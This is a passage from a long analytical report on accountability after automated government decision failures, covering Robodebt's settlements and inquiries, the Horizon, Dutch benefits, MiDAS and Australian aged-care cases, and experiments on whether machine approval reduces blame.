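Recipients began a class action on the day of that announcement, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the morning the trial was due to start. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, reports in *New robodebt class action settlement* that group members received about A$112 million in 2022.

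In September 2024, after the Royal Commission reported, the recipients' lawyers appealed the settlement. The government then agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) divides this into A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside the main orders from 2021 and approved the new settlement. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so compensation averages about A$3,800 each before any share goes to the company that funded the lawsuit.

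This is the first of Bovens's four ways around the problem of many hands, in which a forum treats the organization as the actor. It let people receive compensation without anyone having to prove which official had done what. The money came from the public, so those officials paid nothing.

### What happened to the people involved

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, spent 303 hours questioning 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. A royal commission cannot punish anyone, so she referred individuals to other bodies in a chapter sealed to protect any future trial.

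One of those bodies was the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials. Its *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that independent reviewers examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Of these breaches, 42 were failures of care and diligence, 38 were failures to uphold the service's values, 10 concerned honesty and integrity, and 7 concerned false or misleading information. A single act could breach several parts of the code, so the officials committed fewer than 97 separate acts of misconduct.

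The commission named only Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each led Human Services. It found that Campbell had failed to make sure staff sought legal advice in 2017, allowed a culture that kept problems from getting proper attention, and restarted averaging when she knew or should have known that the debts might be inaccurate. Leon told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and was later slow to get the Solicitor-General's advice and act on it.

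Some former department heads argued that the law gave the commission no power to investigate them, and Parliament had to amend it in August 2024 so that these inquiries could cover the two former heads. Even then, the commission could not sanction anyone who had left the public service, including those two, although some of those who had left might otherwise have been dismissed. For officials who had stayed, the recommended penalties included reprimands, fines, a pay cut and two demotions.

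The National Anti-Corruption Commission received referrals for six people, five officials and Morrison. In April 2024 it decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had committed "officer misconduct" through a mistake in handling a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation, which a deputy commissioner led. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), published that March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and cleared the other four. The government released the sealed chapter the same week.

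| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged in the sealed chapter | What later inquiries found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal left out averaging and its legal problems, and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman |
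| Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, stopped work on legal advice, and told consultants not to deliver a report | No corrupt conduct; 12 breaches of the code of conduct on other grounds |
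| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | May have known that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |
| Renée Leon, later head of Human Services | Not one of the six people referred to the anti-corruption commission | 13 breaches of the code of conduct |

The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell deceived two Social Services officials in February 2015, when he told them that the revised plan would not use averaging and deleted the reference to it from the draft. It did not find that he intended to mislead Cabinet. By the time the committee met, the two officials had realized that the plan still used averaging and had come to believe it was lawful, so Withnell's deception doesn't by itself explain why Cabinet approved an unlawful scheme. The commission also blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager, and "profound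 ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the system. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation.

The commission found that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first response to the Ombudsman's inquiry, then knowingly gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of why Social Services had dropped its objection.

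Neither case went to prosecutors. The commission can force people to answer its questions, but a court can't use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell had admitted under questioning to always having known that the plan involved averaging, and Wilson had conceded that she probably left out the 2014 advice. Without these statements, the National Anti-Corruption Commission saw no prospect of proving the cases beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* calls this rule "use immunity" and explains that it lets investigators uncover the truth by giving up the chance to punish the person who tells it. The two officials gave the public a fuller explanation partly because they did not have to fear that it would convict them.

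Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes a former nurse in Melbourne who had an agreed payment plan when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### Why the inquiries disagreed

The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission read much of the same evidence and reached different conclusions about Morrison. They differed largely over how much a minister may trust a document that officials have approved.

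Morrison's February briefing stated that the plan needed new legislation. A few weeks later, the Cabinet proposal stated that it didn't. The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have noticed the contradiction and asked about it. The anti-corruption commission replied that departments often changed their positions while developing a policy, and that ministers treated the final proposal as a "warranty" from department heads that it covered every important issue. Morrison's portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, working mainly from Finance Department summaries. The anti-corruption commission accepted that Morrison saw no inconsistency and blamed the two departments for failing to warn ministers.

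Morrison was in some ways like the reviewer at the lender, approving many cases quickly by relying on a result that someone else had produced. But Morrison had already read and signed the earlier warning, and a minister can demand an explanation from a department, whereas the reviewer saw only a score. The anti-corruption commission replied that if Morrison had asked, Social Services would probably have said that it now understood the plan better and considered it lawful. This seems plausible, but the question would then have failed because the department was wrong, which doesn't show that there was no reason to ask it.

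The two inquiries also differed over whether averaging was new. The anti-corruption commission heard that compliance officers had long used it when they couldn't find better information. The Royal Commission had heard from four Social Services officials who knew of no such practice. Both inquiries accepted that two of the scheme's designers honestly saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new.

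Officers had averaged a person's income after looking for payslips and failing to find them. The new system did so when the person hadn't answered a letter, which was sometimes sent to an address they had left years earlier. The arithmetic was the same, but the designers had removed the investigation that gave the average what little value it had as evidence.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the bodies had different jobs. The Public Service Commission had to decide whether officials had met a professional standard, which didn't require proving intent. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether they had acted corruptly. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but pointed out that serious maladministration is often not corruption. For example, the Public Service Commission rejected the claims that Campbell had misled Cabinet, stopped work on legal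 advice and mishandled the consultants' contract, but still found 12 breaches, mostly for things she had failed to do. The rejected claims closely match the three allegations in the sealed chapter.

### What automation added

Without automation, the scheme would have been too small to be worthwhile. The projected savings depended on hundreds of thousands of reviews, and compliance officers had managed about 20,000 a year. The anti-corruption commission said that only automatic averaging could have produced the savings, and that every department that checked the figures must have understood this.

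It also meant that nobody had to decide that a particular person owed money. An officer reading the shop worker's file would probably have seen that benefit payments started in the same month that the wages stopped, and might have phoned the employer. The system had no such step, and whether its output legally counted as a decision is a separate question. Once a debt existed, few people could explain it. The notices didn't show the calculation, and Human Services staff struggled with the software too.

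In 2015 Human Services tried an unlawful version of the scheme that needed little software. Staff handled the cases manually but still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Having a person handle the case was no protection if that person had to follow the same rule.

Some apparent faults of the technology were also choices. Staff drew on "behavioural insights" when they deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. When the online system worked badly, the department hired many temporary staff to handle inquiries but kept averaging people's income. These decisions created much of the accountability sink around the system. A telephone line alone would not have removed it, because complaints would still have had to reach someone with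 the power to stop the averaging.

The legal failures did not depend on automation. Officials removed references to income averaging from a Cabinet document, withheld advice from the Ombudsman, left an unwelcome legal opinion in draft and ignored tribunal decisions.

### Was the machine the shield?

The automated system largely shielded the department from accountability to people who received debt notices. It produced a figure that nobody could readily explain, and the recipient had to prove it wrong. Those who reached the tribunal could get their own debt canceled, but the department made sure that this changed nothing for anyone else.

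The claim is a much poorer fit for how officials defended themselves. The disciplinary taskforce reported that very senior leaders blamed "their peers, their leaders and, most disappointingly, their junior staff", while others said they had been too busy. The taskforce described common themes and did not list every excuse, so somebody may have told investigators that the software had calculated the debts, but that doesn't seem to have been a popular defense. The Australian Public Service Commission also rejected the excuse that nobody had told the person in charge, and criticized officials who wrote "we need to discuss" in emails so that they could later deny knowing something.

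Ministers publicly insisted that nothing had really changed and that the department was assessing income as it always had. This was nearly the opposite of arguing that a new and objective system had found the debts, because it used the reputation of the old human process to defend the automated one.

The approvals that gave people the most protection also came from humans. Ministers relied on the departments' assurance that the scheme needed no legislation, and Social Services relied on its lawyer's 2017 opinion. Ministers and officials also cited the Ombudsman's April 2017 report against journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee. Officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, which was supposed to hold the departments to account, and then used its conclusion as a shield for more than two years.

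These shields delayed accountability more than they prevented it. Officials eventually had to explain themselves at length, and several lost their reputations. The consequences after that were limited for reasons that had little to do with computers. Some people had retired, the anti-corruption commission could not pass its best evidence to a court, and much of the worst conduct was careless but not corrupt. Until 2029, the two former heads of Human Services must disclose their breaches if they apply for public service work and someone asks.

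## Where did the blame go in other public systems?

Robodebt's officials mostly defended themselves by citing approvals from other humans. In other schemes, public bodies in Britain, the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia also let software approve decisions that harmed people. The cases differ in who took the blame first, who knew about the faults, and who eventually faced consequences.

### Britain's Post Office Horizon

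In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and if the till held less, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. The Post Office could also prosecute sub-postmasters, since private bodies in England and Wales can bring criminal cases.

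Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should hold £20,000 and the sub-postmaster counts £14,000. The sub-postmaster may have stolen £6,000, a clerk may have made a mistake with a customer's money, or the software may have recorded a transaction twice. The shortfall looks the same in all three cases, and sub-postmasters had little access to the records they needed to find the cause. Many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. A sub-postmaster who signed the accounts anyway, so the branch could open the next morning, risked a charge of false accounting.

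The law made the third explanation hard to raise. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that proposes legal reforms, and courts went back to an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. There are decent reasons for this, since prosecutors rely on phone records and breath tests every day, and proving each device sound would slow down thousands of routine cases. But only Fujitsu and the Post Office, the sub-postmasters' accuser, held the evidence of Horizon's faults that sub-postmasters needed to rebut the presumption.

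In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, after a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Misra was pregnant when she went to prison. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the same engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and not disclosed them to the courts. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. The legal presumption that computers work correctly was therefore only part of the problem, because defendants would have had the evidence to rebut it if the Post Office had disclosed the bugs.

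The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on replacing it.

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. A timeline from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) shows that the public inquiry began in 2020 and became statutory in June 2021, which gave it the power to compel witnesses. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes his finding that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Witnesses had been "very reluctant" to accept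 this.

Nigel Railton, who chairs the Post Office, apologized without reservation to everyone affected. In the same statement (Post Office, 2025), he said that "lots of people made choices over two decades." This is the problem of many hands, but the Post Office had found it much easier to identify an individual when the suspect was a sub-postmaster.

Consequences for those above the sub-postmasters have come slowly. Paula Vennells, a former Post Office chief executive, lost a royal honor in 2024. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported in mid-2026 that the rest of the inquiry's findings could not appear before September, and that police were waiting for them before recommending any charges to prosecutors. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports more than £1.2 billion in compensation to 9,100 people. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear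 Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's software played a smaller part, because it selected people to investigate but did not set the debt. The authority paid childcare benefits to parents in advance and checked some claims afterward. From 2013 it used a risk model that scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of why the model had flagged an application, much like the reviewer at the invented lender.

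The next step ruined families. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a small error could cost a parent the whole benefit. If a parent had received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid the last €300 of their own share of the costs, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. It also refused payment plans to parents it labeled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble this way. The risk model played no part in some of these cases, because the authority also investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their customers at once.

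The strongest approval for this harshness came from the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, which accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Officials could point to its rulings whenever anyone complained.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned managers that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice. (In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating the victims.) *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, criticized ministers, civil servants, lawmakers and judges.

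The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. The finance ministry had reported its own tax authority for possible discrimination and extortion by officials, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, which one part of the state paid to another. The resignation was a real political consequence, but it fell mostly on ministers who had not handled the cases. Most of the officials who handled them kept their jobs.

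### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went furthest in letting software decide, because its system could find a person guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. The state's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 and cut staff at about the same time. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The software compared what a claimant had reported with employers' records. One of its methods spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt's averaging.
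2. Where the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once they found work.
3. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or chose the wrong option, the system recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

A disputed US$1,000 could therefore become a debt of US$5,000 before interest. Fraud also requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of what someone intended two years earlier.

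The agency's first review covered 22,427 of these automated findings and reversed 93% of them. A larger review in 2017 found an error rate of 85% among 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone. Among 22,589 cases in which an employee had been involved, the rate was lower but still 44%. The two groups may have differed to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much human involvement reduced errors.

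Claimants' lawyers were complaining by 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. When claimants sued, the state mainly argued first that they had sued too late, and then that they couldn't claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. These defenses had little to do with the software. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state agreed that October to pay US$20 million. The agency's director had moved to another state job in 2017.

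### Aged-care assessments in Australia

Australia's home-care assessments are still in dispute. This is the only one of these cases in which the law itself forbids a human to override the software's result.

Since November 2025, the Support at Home program has funded care for older people who live at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm rates what the person can do, accounts for how far their needs are already met, and adjusts for complicating factors. It then produces a funding level, which an official called an assessment delegate formally approves.

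Assessors cannot override this level for ongoing home support, according to internal guidance from October 2025 released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). If the tool recommends level 5, the assessor has to accept it, because the program's rules allow no other classification. The screen still has an override function that prompts for a reason, but the guidance reserves it for residential care and short-term programs such as end-of-life care. The department also planned to monitor who used it and raise misuse with the organizations that employ assessors.

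This leaves the delegate as the legal decision-maker for a decision the delegate can't change. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a 2026 hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what such a person was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the assessor decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers accurately represent the applicant. On this view, the assessor is responsible for the inputs but not for the result. When senators asked who had removed the override, another official, Greg Pugh, said the decision was "made by government" during the 2024–25 budget process. The hearing also established that the algorithm doesn't use what assessors write in free-text boxes.

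*The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the president of Australia's college of psychiatrists warned against making clinicians "carry responsibility" for systems they barely control, which describes a moral crumple zone without using the term. The medical device regulator told Weisenberger that the tool fell outside its remit because it determines funding, not clinical outcomes.

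The department has a serious argument for the rule. Pugh told senators that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved the highest level of funding in about 20–25% of cases nationally but in as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. An unrestricted override could bring those differences back.

But consistency is less useful if the algorithm is consistently wrong about some people. Kathy Eagar, an aged-care researcher, told the Senate inquiry that a one-point difference in the tool's functional score could change a person's annual budget from about A$41,000 to A$80,000. Experts wrote in Aged Care Insite that the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the care people need.

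The department usually replies that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. It had hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review those data, but Taylor Fry mainly considered whether they could support a classification system used *alongside* human funding decisions. It said that judging whether the system could replace a human was outside the review's scope. In the guidance, the department still cited the 22,000 assessments to explain how anyone could trust the algorithm once assessors lost their discretion.

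Review figures don't show how often the tool gets it wrong. Pugh said that the department had received about 800 requests and finished 181, and that 24 of those (13%) led to a different decision. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of decision. If reviewers must apply the same rules as the tool, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't object when correct answers produce an absurd result.

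The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and making them reviewable, and one on having a body audit them. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. It recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate.

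The government has made concessions but has not restored the override. In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to bring it back, which the governing Labor party opposed. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised a different form of human oversight for contested decisions. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of that year. A Senate committee was not satisfied and called in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

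Disability support may be going the same way. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move toward computer-generated budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Weisenberger reports that assessors there won't be able to change the result either, though this is a journalist's account, not the scheme's own guidance.

### How the four cases differ

| System | What the software approved | Blamed first | Who knew of faults | Consequences for those in charge | Time taken |
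|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The cash a branch should hold | Sub-postmasters | Post Office staff, Fujitsu engineers | One lost honor; no charges as of mid-2026 | About 21 years from launch to the 2021 appeal ruling |
| Dutch benefits | Which claims to investigate | Parents | A lawyer and the managers who got the 2017 advice | Government resigned; no officials prosecuted | About 8 years from risk model to resignation |
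| MiDAS | Findings of fraud | Claimants | Claimants' lawyers by 2015; less clear for managers | Director changed jobs; state paid US$20 million | 9 years from launch to settlement |
| Australian aged care | Funding for home care | Nobody in particular | Assessors and researchers raised concerns | None so far | About 1 year from launch to the Ombudsman's report |

In the Horizon case, the Post Office used the software's figures as evidence to convict named individuals lower in the hierarchy, and a court could send them to prison. In the other three cases, machine approval mainly protected managers and ministers, who could treat a harsh outcome as the product of a procedure. MiDAS is the closest to Horizon because it was also used to accuse people of dishonesty, but the agency generally took their money without having to persuade a judge first.

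The aged-care tool's mistakes may be harder to notice because nobody is accused of wrongdoing. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained £6,000 shortfall knew that the figure was wrong, but an 85-year-old who gets level 5 has no easy way of knowing that one more point would have meant level 8.

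## Does machine approval protect people from blame?

Few of the people in charge of Horizon, the Dutch benefits system or MiDAS faced serious consequences, but their lawyers and the passage of time may have protected them more than the software did. Experiments can change whether a machine is involved while keeping everything else the same. They can also separate two questions that are mixed together in real scandals: whether onlookers blame a person less for relying on a machine, and whether people decide differently because they expect less blame.

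### Paying to punish

The clearest evidence for a shield comes from a laboratory experiment at a German university. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 participants up to five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. The substitute was another participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as the people in the room. The experimenters drew one of the ten answers at random and paid a third person extra if it was correct, so a poor choice could cost that person money.

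That third person could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible outcome before learning what had happened. These were the average amounts for a wrong answer:

| Available substitute | Chooser used own work | Chooser delegated | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

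Even after a failure, people rewarded choosers in every group on average. But choosers who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than choosers whose own work had failed. Delegating to a human made no significant difference. After a correct answer, neither kind of delegation significantly changed the reward, so choosers didn't lose credit for success by relying on a machine.

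Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but they report no direct test of that comparison. Delegating had a significant effect of 4.43 units with the algorithm and an insignificant effect of 0.97 units with a human, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.7 for the 3.46-unit gap, so chance could easily have produced it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that delegating to a machine led to a milder response to failure than doing the work oneself.

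*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes another experiment with real money, in which the machine only gave advice. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset program. Some first read advice, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, that recommended one of the two options. A representative US sample of 633 evaluators then judged every combination of advice and choice. An evaluator could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

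Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, and 6.12 on those who had been selfish despite advice to be generous. They spent 4.34 on those who had followed selfish advice, about a fifth less than on those with no advice, which saved the person punished about 13 pence. Punishment was almost the same whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35), in a preregistered study large enough to detect a one-point difference reliably. On this evidence, a recommendation from software reduces punishment about as much as one from a colleague.

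The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a 100-point scale. When someone had followed selfish advice, they assigned 37.8 points to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI. People advised by an AI therefore kept slightly more of the responsibility, although this analysis was exploratory and punishment didn't show the same difference. One possible reason is that evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, so they may have paid little attention to whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

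### Blaming a judge or a loan officer

Legal scholars have worried more about judges. Harry Surden, a law professor, imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score, so the judge is safest following the software's recommendation.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would respond this way. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge.

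Across two US samples of 923 and 1,842 people, following an algorithm that recommended probation increased blame for the judge by about 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone. Overruling an algorithm that recommended prison increased it by about 6%. Respondents did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects, and approval from both the officer and the algorithm didn't protect the judge either.

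These increases were small. They didn't affect whether respondents would vote for the judge, and they weren't statistically significant in a third sample of 1,423 people. This evidence is too weak to conclude that algorithms make judges look worse. But Ozer and colleagues had predicted that agreeing with the algorithm would reduce blame, and they found no sign of that in any sample.

The third sample suggests a reason. When the judge had agreed with the algorithm, respondents were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who thought so assigned more blame. As one respondent put it, "they hold the office." To someone with this view, a judge who cites the software admits to not having done the job. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis isn't very robust.

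Blame also varied with respondents' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Surden's judge might therefore have good reason to worry about blame from some audiences.

The experiments closest to the invented lender are in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Its four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, all described a two-member team that processed loan applications. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it.

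Participants divided responsibility between the employee and the other member on a 100-point scale, and gave the employee 7 to 13 points more when the other member was an AI. They did this even when they imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Part of the reason seems to be that they saw the AI as less free to act differently. This accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it.

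This is some experimental support for the moral crumple zone. In one study, people who imagined working with an AI assigned themselves 48 of the 100 responsibility points, compared with 41 for people who imagined working with a colleague. The reviewer at the lender could expect a larger share of the responsibility than if a colleague had calculated the score. But the studies weren't preregistered, and they compared working with an AI to working with a colleague, not to working alone. A loan officer who works alone has no one to share responsibility with, so the AI may still have taken some responsibility off people, only less than a colleague would have.

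### Why the experiments disagree

| Situation | Role of the machine | Measure | Compared with | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle answers that affect a stranger's pay | Replaced the person's work | Real money | Using one's own work | More lenient treatment after failure |
| Selfish choice | Gave advice | Real money | Receiving no advice | Less punishment after selfish advice, from either source |
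| Probation, then a fatal crash | Gave advice | Survey rating | Deciding alone | No protection, and perhaps slightly more blame |
| Faulty loan decisions | Shared the work | Survey rating | Working with a colleague | More responsibility |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much control the person kept. In the puzzle experiment, people who delegated had no further influence on the answer. The judge made the final decision and could have sent the driver to prison. If this explains the results, machine approval should protect people better when the software acts alone than when someone has to confirm its output. The lender's manager might then get some leniency for a bad loan the software granted by itself, while the reviewer who confirmed the refusals would get very little. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

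The two experiments that found leniency used real money, and the two that didn't used ratings. A survey respondent can blame the judge, the algorithm and the probation officer at once without paying anything. The stakes also differed, and it is easier to forgive a wrong puzzle answer that cost a stranger a little money than a decision that led to someone's death. Unlike people solving puzzles in a laboratory, judges also have a public duty to use their own judgment.

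The choice of comparison explains much of the rest. Leib and colleagues' ratings and the loan studies both suggest that an AI takes slightly less responsibility off a person than another human would. Only the puzzle experiment suggests the opposite, and its comparison between machines and humans is too imprecise to provide much evidence. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. Feier and colleagues cite one group of studies in which people who monitored an AI received less blame than people who worked alone, and another study in which sharing a decision with a machine rather than a human made no significant difference to feelings of responsibility or guilt.

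A person who acted on someone else's approval can sometimes expect a milder response. There is no good evidence yet that a machine's approval softens the response more than a human's does.

### Bail in Kentucky

Decision-makers may expect more protection than these experiments suggest. The best evidence that a recommendation changes what they do comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky. A court officer telephoned judges with information about the defendant and the alleged offense, and the judges usually decided within a few minutes. The information could include a risk level, based on a checklist, that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

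In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk." The state calculated risk scores the same way as before, but the law recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting it in only 32%.

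This was a useful natural experiment because judges already had access to the risk levels, so the recommendation added almost no information about any defendant. If algorithms influence judges only by improving their predictions, bail decisions should have stayed about the same.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law told police to stop making arrests for many minor offenses, so Albright excluded those offenses to avoid comparing different kinds of defendants. One research design compared the change in lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation didn't cover. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

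The other design was limited to defendants close to the line between scores of 13 and 14. These defendants were similar, but after June 2011 only those with 13 or less got the recommendation. Being just below the line raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" on one side of the line and "high" on the other. Defendants just above the line were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

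Discussing the risk level was optional before the law and mandatory afterward, so some judges may also have been responding to a prediction they hadn't previously heard. To estimate how often judges had already used risk levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation itself, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the line.

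Albright also checked people charged with misdemeanors who had a risk score of zero. A judge wouldn't need software to recognize them as low risk, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### How blame could change the decision

Albright explains the result by pointing out that some of a judge's mistakes are easier to see than others. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person the judge jailed would have caused no trouble. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky defendant whose bail a judge set at $7,500 in 2018. The defendant couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial, so nobody will find out what would have happened if the defendant had been released.

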